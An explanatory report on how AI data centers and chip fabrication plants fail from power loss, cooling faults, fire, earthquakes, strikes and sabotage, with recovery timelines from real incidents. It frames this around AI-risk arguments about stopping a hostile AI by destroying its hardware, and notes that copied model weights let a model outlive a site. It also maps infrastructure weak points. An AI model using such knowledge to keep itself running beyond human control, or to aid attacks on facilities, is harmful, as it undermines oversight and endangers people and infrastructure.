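# The physical vulnerability of data centers and chip fabrication plants

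## What data centers and chip plants are, and what it means to disable one

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses and runs large computer systems. A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Artificial intelligence depends on both, since companies train and run their AI models in data centers, on chips made in fabs. Both kinds of site are large, fixed in place and full of equipment that is slow to replace. Their vulnerability depends on how hard they are to disable and, more importantly, how long they would stay disabled. Any site that runs on electricity will stop if the electricity fails, but a stoppage of a few hours rarely matters to anyone except the owner and the customers.

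How hard data centers and chip plants are to disable matters to people who study AI risk because two of their arguments depend on it. One is that states can deter each other from reckless AI development by threatening each other's data centers. The other is that people could stop a hostile AI system by destroying the computers it runs on. Both arguments are weaker if the sites are hard to disable, or if the work soon resumes somewhere else.

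### Inside an AI data center

Most of the computing in an AI data center happens on accelerators, chips that specialize in AI calculations. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A site for training and running AI models may need tens of thousands of them, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026). An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as the general-purpose processor in an ordinary data center, and all of that electricity ends up as heat.

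Operators stack the accelerators in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 GPUs, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts. Fortune (2026) reported that the new racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors of older sites.

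Everything else on the site supports the racks. Electricity comes from the grid, a power plant next door, or both. Batteries even out the voltage, and backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the main supply fails. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries their heat to a water circuit, and large machines outdoors release the heat into the air. Optical fiber connects the accelerators so that many of them can work on one calculation. Fortune reports that, according to OpenAI, the fiber in its data center in Abilene, Texas, could circle the Earth 16 times.

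The accelerators are of little use without the other three systems. A cooling fault, for example, can slow a site considerably before anything breaks, because many chips slow down automatically to avoid overheating (Congressional Research Service, *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, 2026).

A data center's size is usually measured by its power, because the available power limits how many chips the site can run. IT power is the power the computers draw, excluding cooling and losses. Industry analysts call a site "hyperscale" when it can draw more than 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American households use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest site it tracked in November at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ten times the hyperscale threshold and more than San Diego's average draw. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is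 off by more than a factor of 1.4. A 1,000-megawatt site that held only racks like Nvidia's would have fewer than 10,000 racks, containing several hundred thousand accelerators.

A site of that kind takes around two years to build, though xAI reportedly finished its first large cluster in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If a disaster destroys the equipment but spares the building, the owner keeps something valuable but loses about two thirds of the original investment.

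### Inside a fab

A fab turns blank wafers, typically 300 millimeters across, into finished chips by building them up in microscopic layers. *Semiconductor device manufacture*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, describes the cycle. A machine lays a thin film on the wafer. Another coats it with a light-sensitive polymer and shines light through a patterned mask, a step called lithography. Developing the polymer leaves some areas bare, and other machines etch those areas away or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The wafer is then heated and polished before the next layer begins. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two to four months.

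An advanced wafer may go through the lithography cycle 80 times or more, and on the most critical layers each pattern has to line up with the one below to within two nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. At this scale a single stray particle can ruin a transistor or short-circuit a metal line. Fabs therefore work in clean rooms, where fans and filters hold the air to a few particles per cubic meter and other systems keep the temperature steady and limit vibration.

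Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as four levels, three of which support the clean room. Fans sit above it, and pumps, gas and liquid lines, electrical panels and chillers sit below. Intel counts 1,200 production tools, most of them costing millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. It says a fab costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. *What are Semiconductors*, an industry primer, puts the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion and the clean room at the size of four American football fields. Both sets of figures are some years old.

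A data center consists largely of identical racks, so a site that loses a tenth of them can in principle keep nine tenths of its output, at least for jobs that do not need the whole machine at once. In a fab, by contrast, every wafer has to pass through every step in a sequence. If no working tool remains for one step, no wafer can get past it, even if every other tool is undamaged.

### Interruption, damage and destruction

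"Disabled" can mean anything from losing power for an afternoon to being destroyed, so it helps to divide losses into three grades by what happened to the equipment. The examples here are invented.

In an interruption, the site stops operating but its equipment survives. For example, a storm brings down the power line to a data center, the generators fail to start, and the computers stay off until the utility fixes the line two days later. At a chip plant, a burst water main stops production for a day. The staff scrap some half-finished wafers, but every tool still works.

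Damage means the owner has to replace part of the equipment. For example, a fire might burn out one electrical room in a data center, leaving a third of the racks without power until new gear arrives. At a fab, smoke from a small fire might spread through one corner of the clean room and ruin thirty tools, while the rest need only cleaning.

A site is destroyed when its owner has to rebuild it. For example, a flood could undermine a data center and make the hall collapse, destroying the racks. An earthquake could crack a fab's foundations so badly that engineers condemn the building, and leave most of the tools inside beyond repair.

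The grades don't directly measure how long a site will be out of operation. A site with intact equipment but no grid connection could stand idle for a year, while a damaged site with spares in a warehouse might be running again in a week. The grades also depend on where one draws the site's boundary. A fire that levels one of eight buildings on a campus has destroyed that building but only damaged the campus.

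### Service, data and hardware

A single event can cause three separate losses: the service the site provides to its users, the data it holds, and its hardware. Each recovers at a different speed because each depends on something different.

Service can return first, since the work can move to another site. How fast depends on what the owner prepared. In 2010 NIST, the US standards institute, published a contingency guide for federal agencies that distinguishes hot sites, which have all the necessary computers and staff, from cold sites, which have space, power and network connections but no computers. Moving to a cold site takes longer because the equipment has to arrive first. The guide also warns that several organizations may have contracts for the same alternate site, which may not have room for all of them if a disaster hits many at once. AI companies could face a similar shortage,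 since one that loses several hundred thousand accelerators can resume its work elsewhere only if someone has that many to spare.

Lost data can be recovered only if a copy survives elsewhere, and recovery then takes as long as copying does. NIST therefore has planners set two separate targets. The recovery time objective is the longest that a system may stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the moment before the disruption to which the owner can restore the data. A firm that backs up every midnight and loses its computers at six in the evening loses eighteen hours of data, even if its service returns within minutes. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also data. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on other suitable machines, so losing a data center need not mean losing the AI that ran there.

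Hardware is usually restored last, because somebody has to manufacture, ship and install it. Drones struck Amazon's cloud sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. By September, most customers were running elsewhere, some data was beyond recovery, and Amazon was still replacing equipment, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

The same division works for a fab, with some adjustment. The service is the supply of finished chips, the data are the process settings and production records, and the hardware is the building and its tools. Half-finished wafers don't fit neatly into any of these categories, so it is simplest to count them as lost output. That part of the loss is at most about four months of work per wafer.

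### Repair time

Repair time is the time from the loss until the site again delivers its former output. Many jobs run at the same time, so repair time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order: safe access to the site, inspection, ordering, delivery, installation and testing.

Suppose a fire damages a data center (the numbers here are invented). Firefighters and safety officers let the engineers in after two weeks, and the engineers need three more weeks to find out what they must replace. They order three kinds of parts on the same day. After the last part is installed, testing takes another three weeks.

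| Part | Lead time (order to delivery) | Installation | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Cooling pumps | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Transformer | 60 weeks | 4 weeks | 64 weeks |

The parts arrive and go in independently, so only the slowest counts:

repair time = access + inspection + longest (lead time + installation) + testing = 2 + 3 + 64 + 3 = 72 weeks

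Paying extra to get the pumps in half the time would not bring the site back any sooner, since they could arrive 49 weeks late without delaying it. A spare transformer that arrived in six weeks would shorten the transformer's chain of steps to ten weeks. The pumps would then be the slowest part, and the site would be back after 23 weeks instead of 72.

In practice, managers order the obvious replacements before the inspection ends and restart in stages, so a site may deliver half its output long before the repair is officially complete. Early estimates also tend to be too short, because nobody can list the parts needed before inspecting the damage. After the first drone strike, Amazon estimated that restoring connectivity would take several hours, then "at least a day" once the damage had spread, as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.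 Two months later, it told customers to expect several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

If a fab's line is empty when the tools restart after the last test, the first new wafers take another two to four months to travel through it before customers receive any chips from them.

### Strike and sabotage

Two kinds of deliberate attack can cause these losses. A strike is an attack from outside with military weapons, such as missiles or drones. Sabotage is covert damage by insiders or small groups. A software intrusion that leaves the equipment unharmed is neither a strike nor sabotage.

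Strikes and sabotage differ in who can carry them out and how they delay repairs. A strike normally requires the resources of a state or an organized armed force, and it is hard to mistake for an accident. Repeated strikes can also delay the start of repairs, because engineers cannot safely enter a site that is still under fire. Sabotage requires access to the site, which many people have. Thousands of workers from many organizations help to build a gigawatt-scale data center, and Epoch AI points out that vetting all of them is hard. After sabotage, inspection may well be the slowest step, because the owner has reason to distrust even equipment that looks fine until investigators know what the saboteur touched.

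Fires, floods and power failures break the same equipment as strikes and sabotage, and owners turn to the same suppliers to repair or replace it. They are also far more common than attacks, so they are the natural place to start in studying how these sites fail.

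## How data centers fail when they lose power, cooling or a building

The computers in a data center need steady power and cooling. If either fails for long, they stop, but usually without damage, because they switch themselves off before the heat can ruin them. Fire, smoke and water can destroy equipment, and recent accidents show that recovery then takes much longer.

### From the grid to the chip

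Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage. On-site transformers lower the voltage in steps, and switchgear (large circuit breakers and their controls) divides the current among the halls. Before it reaches the racks, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, typically a bank of batteries that keeps the computers running when the grid fails. Power supplies in the racks then convert it to the low voltage the chips use.

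The batteries only need to last until the diesel generators take over, which can often happen in 10 to 20 seconds. Google Cloud's report on an outage in London says the affected facility had about five minutes of battery time (Google Cloud, 2026). Once running, the generators can power a site for as long as fuel keeps arriving.

Engineers measure spare capacity against N, the amount of equipment a site needs to carry its full load. A site with N+1 generators has one more than it needs. A site with 2N power has two complete supply paths, each able to carry the full load. Many operators use 2N for the supply to the racks and N+1 for bulky machines such as generators and chillers. An AI company may accept less spare capacity for training, since a training run can resume from its last saved copy.

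Two paths are far safer than one as long as their faults are independent. If each path is out one day in 100, both are out together one day in 10,000, or about one day every 27 years. This calculation doesn't hold when a single cause can disable both paths, or when staff have already switched one off for repairs.

Redundant systems can fail when one is already out of service or when the same conditions strain them all. On October 20, 2026, one of the London facility's two grid feeds was out of service for repairs when an underground cable failed and cut the other. The generators did not start, and the batteries ran down. Three months earlier, a data center in the Netherlands had lost its cooling while construction work kept the backup cooling out of use, according to Google Cloud (2026), which had customers' machines there. Hot weather strains all of a site's cooling units at once. Google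 Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) describes how several redundant cooling systems failed together at another London site during the extreme heat of July 2022. That incident lasted almost 39 hours.

### From the chip to the outside air

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the servers, and cooling units pass the warm air over coils of cold water. Pumps move the water to chillers, which work like large refrigerators and release the heat outdoors, often through cooling towers where some water evaporates. Liquid-cooled racks use liquid instead of air to carry heat from the servers to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's water circuit.

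Cooling equipment needs electricity too. Batteries usually keep the computers running but not the chillers, which draw too much power. So when the grid fails, the computers keep producing heat while the chillers have no power until the generators take over. The chillers also need time to restart. *The heat is on but the CRACs are off*, an article in the trade magazine Engineered Systems, gives a sequence in which about eight and a half minutes pass before properly chilled water reaches the cooling units again.

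Faults also spread between the power and cooling systems. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, a failed UPS cut 1.2 megawatts of power in August 2025 and caused every chiller and water pump to shut down. Staff had to switch off computers to reduce the heat, according to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). At the AI cloud company Nebius in February 2026, a short circuit in the cooling system's cabling tripped the power protection and briefly cut off some of the computers, according to the company's *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026).

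### How fast a hall overheats

Suppose the computers in a hall draw 1 megawatt, and warming the air, racks and other contents by one degree Celsius takes 11 megajoules of heat. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so the computers release 60 megajoules a minute. If the cooling stops completely:

warming rate = (heat released − heat removed) / heat capacity = (60 − 0) / 11 ≈ 5.5 degrees per minute

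Without cooling, a hall that starts at 24°C would in less than four minutes pass 44°C, the threshold for safe operation given in Google's report on the Dutch outage. Chillers that need eight and a half minutes to restart would come back too late, so many operators back up pumps and fans with batteries and store cold water in tanks. About 12 cubic meters of water, warming by ten degrees, could absorb the heat released in those eight and a half minutes.

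Older trade figures give similar or shorter times. Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis* says a data center with 5 kilowatts per cabinet will overheat and shut down within three minutes of a power outage, and one with 10 kilowatts per cabinet in less than a minute.

But some halls warm far more slowly. The Dutch hall took just over two hours to reach 44°C. If it also started at 24°C, it warmed by about 0.16 degrees a minute, about 34 times more slowly than the hall in the example. Part of the cooling may have kept working, the hall may have been lightly loaded, or the walls and floor may have absorbed much of the heat. The room temperature also didn't reflect how hot some equipment became. Some network switches were above 60°C after 41 minutes, and storage machines began shutting themselves down well before the room reached its limit.

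A partial failure can develop even more slowly. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading at CME Group, one of the largest derivatives exchanges. The site's owner, CyrusOne, first told clients of problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt at 8:41 p.m. Central time (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), more than 16 hours after that first warning.

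### Why liquid cooling leaves less time

A megawatt of computing fills about a hundred ordinary racks but only ten of the dense racks that AI companies use, so there is much less metal and air to absorb the heat. The coolant absorbs too little heat to make up for this. If a 100-kilowatt rack has 50 liters of water in its own circuit, and the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat, the water warms by about half a degree Celsius per second and is 20 degrees hotter after about 42 seconds.

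If the pumps stop, the chips overheat sooner, because only the small amount of water in the plates is left to absorb their heat. The experimental paper *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* found that a liquid cooling failure can shut down a data center in less than a minute. How quickly a chip heats up also depends on how much it slows itself down. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends, so this figure should be treated with some caution, but it is plausible for a chip with no coolant flow.

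How fast these systems fail in general is still uncertain. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, called for research to measure what happens when chips of up to 1,000 watts lose their coolant flow, and warned that existing infrastructure would probably not protect them. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Uptime Institute, 2023) reports that the industry widely expects liquid cooling to become common, so air-cooled halls are likely to become a smaller share of the total.

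Hot water can also delay the recovery. The engineering firm Cundall reports in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that water in a dense hall heats up within seconds of a power failure. By the time the chillers are ready, it may be too hot for them to start easily. Cundall has seen this happen in Sydney.

Less time to react makes an interruption more likely but does not by itself make damage more likely. A modern processor slows down when it overheats, and shuts off if that does not cool it enough. Vertiv agrees that this protects the silicon but is less confident about the memory and power regulators around the chip.

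### Outages that left the machines intact

Four outages in 2026 with detailed timelines published by the operators fit this pattern. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves Amazon's messages to customers about an overheated data center in Virginia, and the other figures come from Google's and Nebius's own reports.

| Outage | What failed | Power or cooling restored after | Services restored after |
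|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, October | Grid feed, then generators | 80 minutes | About 6 hours |
| Google, Netherlands, July | Cooling, after a voltage dip of 3 milliseconds | Under 5 hours | About 15 hours |
| Amazon, Virginia, May | Cooling | 21.5 hours | Within 28 hours for most machines |
| Nebius, February | Cooling cable, then power protection | Minutes | About 22 hours |

These sites recovered too quickly to have ordered and installed a hall full of new servers, which is good evidence that the machines survived. Amazon said its servers had shut down automatically to protect the hardware. In the Netherlands, four storage machines failed from overheating but worked again once the hall had cooled. But the operator there had to repair a backup power unit, and Amazon had not yet recovered a small number of machines and storage volumes when it declared the incident over.

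In all four cases, services took longer to return than power or cooling did, and for Nebius the difference was almost a day. Computers that lose power without warning may leave their storage in an inconsistent state. In London, Google's engineers spent hours checking storage devices and held back other services that would have made the recovery harder. At Nebius, so many machines restarted at once that the software managing them could not keep up. Amazon had to add cooling in steps and switch racks back on as capacity allowed.

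The London outage also affected customers whose machines never lost power. Google runs three availability zones in the region so that two can carry on if one fails. Work from the failed zone overloaded the other two, and some customers could not move because there was not enough spare capacity. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the outage affected Royal Mail and the banks HSBC and Lloyds. Google expected the utility to need until mid-November to repair the damaged cable, longer than it took to restore any of the services.

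CME's outage lasted more than 10 hours. CyrusOne blamed staff and contractors for not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system was then overloaded and temperatures rose. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reported that by that Sunday CyrusOne had installed more backup cooling and described its operations as "stable and secure".

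### How fire, smoke and water ruin equipment

When cooling fails, an overheating server can prevent further damage by shutting down, because the server itself produces the heat. Shutting down does not protect it from a fire, which can melt insulation and solder, warp circuit boards and destroy disks.

Smoke can damage equipment far beyond the reach of the flames. Many cables have PVC insulation, which gives off hydrogen chloride when it burns. The gas combines with moisture to form hydrochloric acid, which corrodes copper tracks and connectors. The corrosion can continue for weeks, so a server that works the day after a fire may fail later. Soot is mostly carbon, and some of it conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits where it settles on a board. It also clogs fans and heat sinks. Staff therefore need to clean the equipment before switching it on, even in rooms the fire never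 entered.

Water from a hose or sprinkler contains enough dissolved salts to short-circuit a machine that is switched on. If the machine has no power, the main danger is corrosion, and quick drying and cleaning may save it. Putting out a fire can therefore add to the damage. After the drone strikes of March 2026, Amazon reported water damage from firefighting as well as structural damage.

Lithium-ion batteries make this trade-off worse. A faulty cell can heat itself until it and its neighbors catch fire, and gas that smothers an ordinary fire does little to cool them. Water cools them better but can damage nearby servers. Firefighters faced that choice in September 2025 at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon, where batteries and computers shared a room. They limited their use of water to protect the data and relied on gases such as carbon dioxide, which slowed the firefighting.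 The room reached 160°C, and all 384 battery packs burned, according to Asia Business Daily's *384 Battery Packs Destroyed in NIRS Fire... Government Work Networks 'Paralyzed'*.

### The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

A fire broke out on the night of March 9–10, 2021, at a data center site of the French cloud company OVHcloud in Strasbourg. BEA-RI (2022), the French investigator of industrial accidents, found that the fire started on the ground floor of one building and quickly spread through all of it. It also partly destroyed 4 of the 12 rooms in the building next door. Firefighters had it under control at about 10 a.m., after the power was cut and a fireboat arrived.

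The investigators could not establish a definite cause for the OVHcloud fire. It began in a power room, where sensors had recorded high moisture near an inverter (a device that converts battery power for the computers) during the previous hour, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*. None of the site's buildings had an automatic extinguishing system, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*.

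Two other data centers on the site did not burn but also went offline. Workers had to isolate the electrical systems, inspect the buildings, clean the equipment and restart it in stages. The partly burned building never reopened, and more than two months after the fire OVHcloud was still restoring customers' servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes*. Many customers had no backups, some because they hadn't realized they needed to buy them.

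The Daejeon fire shows recovery in more detail, because the government counted its systems as they came back. The fire started while contractors were moving aging batteries away from the computers as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). One battery sparked at about 8:15 p.m. on September 26, and the fire was not completely out until 6 p.m. the next day. It gutted one computer room. All 709 government systems at the center stopped, according to the official account, the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

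The burned room held 96 systems, about 15 percent of the 647 officials first counted. Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025) reported that more than half of the 647 were on the same floor. Workers had to remove dust from the neighboring rooms before they could restart the equipment there. Cleaning one of those rooms took until October 5, and its power returned only on October 11. Some systems on that floor also depended on others on the floor below, so workers could not fully restore either group without the other.

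About a quarter of the systems were working on October 8, the thirteenth day. Asia Business Daily reported that 89 percent were working by October 31, including all 40 top-priority systems. By November 14 the center had restored all 693 systems that were to stay in Daejeon. The last 16 moved to a site in Daegu, and the recovery ended on December 30, 95 days after the fire.

The government set aside most of its first emergency budget, 130.3 billion won (roughly $90 million), to buy servers and storage and rent other equipment. Another 15.6 billion won was for repairing the building and its electrical systems. Some of the data was never recovered. Officials had kept work files on G-Drive, a shared service with no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The government now plans to close the center by 2030.

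A fire in India in June 2026 triggered an emergency shutdown of networking equipment at a data center that Google used and caused intermittent network problems for some Google Cloud customers, according to Reuters' *Google Cloud outage in India after third-party data centre fire triggers shutdown* (2026). Later that month, The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) reported that a company feared losing more than 20 years of business data after a data center fire in India.

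### Are data centers fragile?

Data centers are fragile in the sense that they are easy to interrupt. A three-millisecond voltage dip disrupted service for some Google customers for most of a day, and a badly drained cooling tower stopped a global exchange. But published cases make such failures look more likely than they are, because a grid fault that the batteries and generators absorb rarely leads to a public report. Interruptions from physical causes are also not unusually long compared with others. Microsoft's worst outage of 2026 lasted over 24 hours and came from a network upgrade and a software bug, according to Haranas.

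The short recovery times also depend on what has failed. Operators can reset a pump or switch to another grid feed in hours, but replacing a main transformer takes far longer.

Partial damage is more serious. In Daejeon, a fire that destroyed about a seventh of the systems stopped all of them, and half were still down weeks later. Much of that delay came from dust, shared utilities and dependencies between systems, and some from the lack of a second site ready to take over. An AI data center would have some of the same problems and more expensive equipment. On Epoch AI's cost assumptions, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power contains about $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment. Soot there could be very costly even if the fire stayed in one room. It is hard to say how much of the equipment could be saved by cleaning, since neither the Strasbourg nor the Daejeon data center had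 halls full of dense, liquid-cooled AI racks.

Accidents are much weaker evidence that data centers are easy to destroy. The Daejeon fire burned for almost 22 hours but gutted only one room. The Strasbourg fire destroyed a whole building, but the site had no automatic extinguishing system, and two other data centers there survived and went back into service. A large AI campus spreads its computers over several buildings, so an accidental fire would probably leave most of the buildings standing, though a military attack could hit several at once.

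## How chip plants stop, and how long they take to restart

Chip plants take longer to restart than data centers, even when nothing is broken. A data center can resume most of its work within hours of a power cut, but a chip plant may need weeks to recover from a cut of a few minutes, because engineers have to check its machines and the interruption ruins many of the wafers in production.

### What a fab needs to keep running

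A clean room stays clean only while its fans are running. The fans filter the air and keep its pressure slightly above the pressure outside, so outside air doesn't leak in. When the fans stop, particles settle on tools and wafers, and staff have to clean the room and measure the air again before production resumes.

A fab needs power that is steady as well as continuous. Many tools work in a vacuum or at several hundred degrees, and a dip of a fraction of a second can trip a pump or a heater in the middle of a step. A large fab can draw as much electricity as a hyperscale data center, but it typically has backup power only for the safety systems and some of the more sensitive tools.

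Fabs rinse wafers many times, and the minerals in tap water would leave a residue, so fabs purify their water until it barely conducts electricity. The water also has to keep flowing, because bacteria can grow in pipes where it stands still. The gases that touch the wafers must be similarly pure. If air leaks into a gas line during a stop, engineers must flush the line and test the gas before using the line again.

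Vibration matters most in lithography, where patterns have to line up very precisely. An earthquake can put a lithography machine out of alignment without breaking any part. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake*, engineers then clean and recalibrate the damaged machines, and often run sample wafers through the undamaged ones to check that they are still precise enough.

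Each of these checks is routine, but every wafer needs every step, so the group of tools that is slowest to pass its tests limits the plant's output.

### How a short stop becomes a long loss

A fab holds far more unfinished wafers than it completes in a day. If it finishes 1,000 wafers a day and each takes 90 days to make, about 90,000 are in production at any time.

A sudden stop can ruin many of the wafers in production. A wafer that is inside an etching machine when the power fails may come out half etched. Others wait too long between steps, because some steps have to follow each other within hours, before the exposed surface reacts with the air. Shaking can break wafers, and particles can spoil them. Engineers can sometimes rescue a wafer by stripping off the light-sensitive layer and repeating the lithography, but they can't undo an etch.

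The loss of output therefore has three parts: the stop itself, the scrapped wafers, and the period when the fab is running again below its normal capacity. Suppose the fab above stops for two days, scraps 10 percent of its unfinished wafers, and then runs at half capacity for six days (the numbers are invented):

output lost = days stopped + (share scrapped × days in process) + (share of capacity missing × days of restart) = 2 + (0.10 × 90) + (0.5 × 6) = 14 days

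So a two-day stop loses the fab two weeks of output, mostly from the scrapped wafers. A fab with spare capacity can make up some of the loss later, but a customer whose wafer was a day from completion may still wait another three months for its replacement.

### Power cuts in Japan and Texas

On June 15, 2019, the power failed for 13 minutes in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and the American company Western Digital jointly made flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. The outage hit all five fabs on the site, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Two weeks later, Toshiba Memory still didn't expect most of the equipment to be working until mid-July, according to its *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Operations* (2019). Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, reported that nearly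 all the joint lines were back to normal at the end of July, 46 days after the outage.

Western Digital expected to lose about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of memory. Shilov (2019), in *Toshiba & WD NAND Production Hit By Power Outage*, put this at about half the company's quarterly supply. That is roughly 45 days' worth, or 5,000 times as long as the power cut. Western Digital estimated its cost at up to $339 million, and Toshiba Memory did not disclose its losses. The outage mostly interrupted production, but it also harmed some equipment. Western Digital's press release, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Power Outage Impacted Yokkaichi Fab Flash Operations of Western Digital/Toshiba* (2019), mentions an impact on both the facilities and the process tools.

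In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of electricity and water. The local utility warned Samsung of a blackout in advance, and the company began shutting down its Austin fab on February 16. The shutdown eventually cost six to eight times as much as an earlier incident, which had cost Samsung about 50 billion won. The week the shutdown began, KED Global had reported a Samsung official's view that, unlike in the earlier incident, the company had suffered no significant damage.

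Asia Business Daily's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'* reported that the fab remained shut down in early March, after power and water had returned, because inspections were taking time. Samsung sent about 300 employees to help. Kim (2021) reported that the fab reached 90 percent of its normal production on March 31, 43 days after the shutdown began. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). Asia Business Daily put the fab's average sales at about 10.7 billion won a day, so the loss equaled 28 to 37 days of sales.

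The warning helped. A Samsung executive said in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* that the company had time to prepare and recovered sooner than it expected. But an orderly shutdown mainly protects the tools and wafers, and the fab still loses weeks of output while it is idle. Data Center Dynamics noted that data centers in Texas kept running through the same storm.

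### Earthquakes at TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, operates in one of the most earthquake-prone places on Earth. In September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake killed more than 2,000 people and cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC has comprehensively strengthened its protection since then, according to DIGITIMES.

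Taiwan's strongest earthquake since 1999, with a magnitude of 7.2, struck on April 3, 2024. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to Futu's *Statement on the Impact of April 3rd Earthquake*, a summary of the company's filing. The power stayed on, the buildings had no structural damage, and the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC had to scrap some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance.

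Early reports described much worse damage. An unnamed source told DIGITIMES that beams and columns had broken in one fab and that all the EUV machines had stopped. The stoppage is plausible, but the broken columns don't fit the company's later statement. Judging damage to a fab from the first day's news is risky, whatever caused it.

On January 21, 2025, a weaker earthquake of magnitude 6.4 cost more. TSMC recorded a loss of NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) after insurance, less than 2 percent of its revenue for that January, although TSMC (2025) again reported no structural damage and normal power and water. Inside sources put the number of scrapped wafers at 10,000 to 20,000, according to T0@st's *Around 20,000 TSMC Wafers Reported Damaged by Earthquake*. Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source, so a smaller one closer to a fab can shake it harder. Aftershocks also continued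 for weeks.

### Fires at Renesas and Asahi Kasei

Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips in cars, had a fire on March 19, 2021, in one building of its Naka factory. An electrical failure started the fire, which destroyed 23 machines, according to Verdict. By Intel's count, that would be about 2 percent of the machines in a typical fab.

Production in the building stopped completely for 29 days. When it restarted on April 17, capacity was just under 10 percent of the former level, and Renesas (2021) aimed for 50 percent by the end of April and 100 percent by the end of May. Capacity reached 88 percent by the end of May, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9*, and the company then expected to finish the recovery by mid-June, once it had installed new polishing machines. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) announced full production as of June 24, 97 days after the fire.

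The fab did not lose 97 days of output, since it was running at part of its capacity for most of that time. If capacity rose steadily between the published figures, the missing capacity adds up to:

29 days at zero + (44 days × 51% missing) + (24 days × 6% missing) ≈ 53 days

Any wafers the fire ruined would add to that. Customers also had to wait for new wafers to go through the production line. At the end of March, Renesas still hoped to restore all its capacity within about ten weeks of the fire, but it expected shipments to return to normal only after about 100 days.

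The fire at Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM), a Japanese maker of chips for audio equipment, was far worse. It broke out in a fab in Nobeoka on October 20, 2020, and firefighters took three days to put it out completely. Part of the structure collapsed on the second day. The fifth floor was so badly damaged that any construction work required great caution, according to Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*.

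Within two weeks of the fire, AKM was preparing to have other companies make its chips rather than wait for a repair, according to SemiMedia's *AKM is preparing for outsourcing production* (2020). Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire* reported that Renesas, which had its own fire five months later, was helping. Nearly six months after the AKM fire, workers were only about to start clearing debris from the fifth floor, and they needed consent from the police and the fire department, according to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant*. By then, a data center owner might be well into installing new servers.

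| Accident | Grade of loss | Output lost | Cost | Time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, earthquake, 2024 | Interruption | Some wafers, most made up within the quarter | $92 million after insurance | 3 days |
| TSMC, earthquake, 2025 | Interruption | 10,000–20,000 wafers (unconfirmed) | About $160 million after insurance | Restarted soon after inspections |
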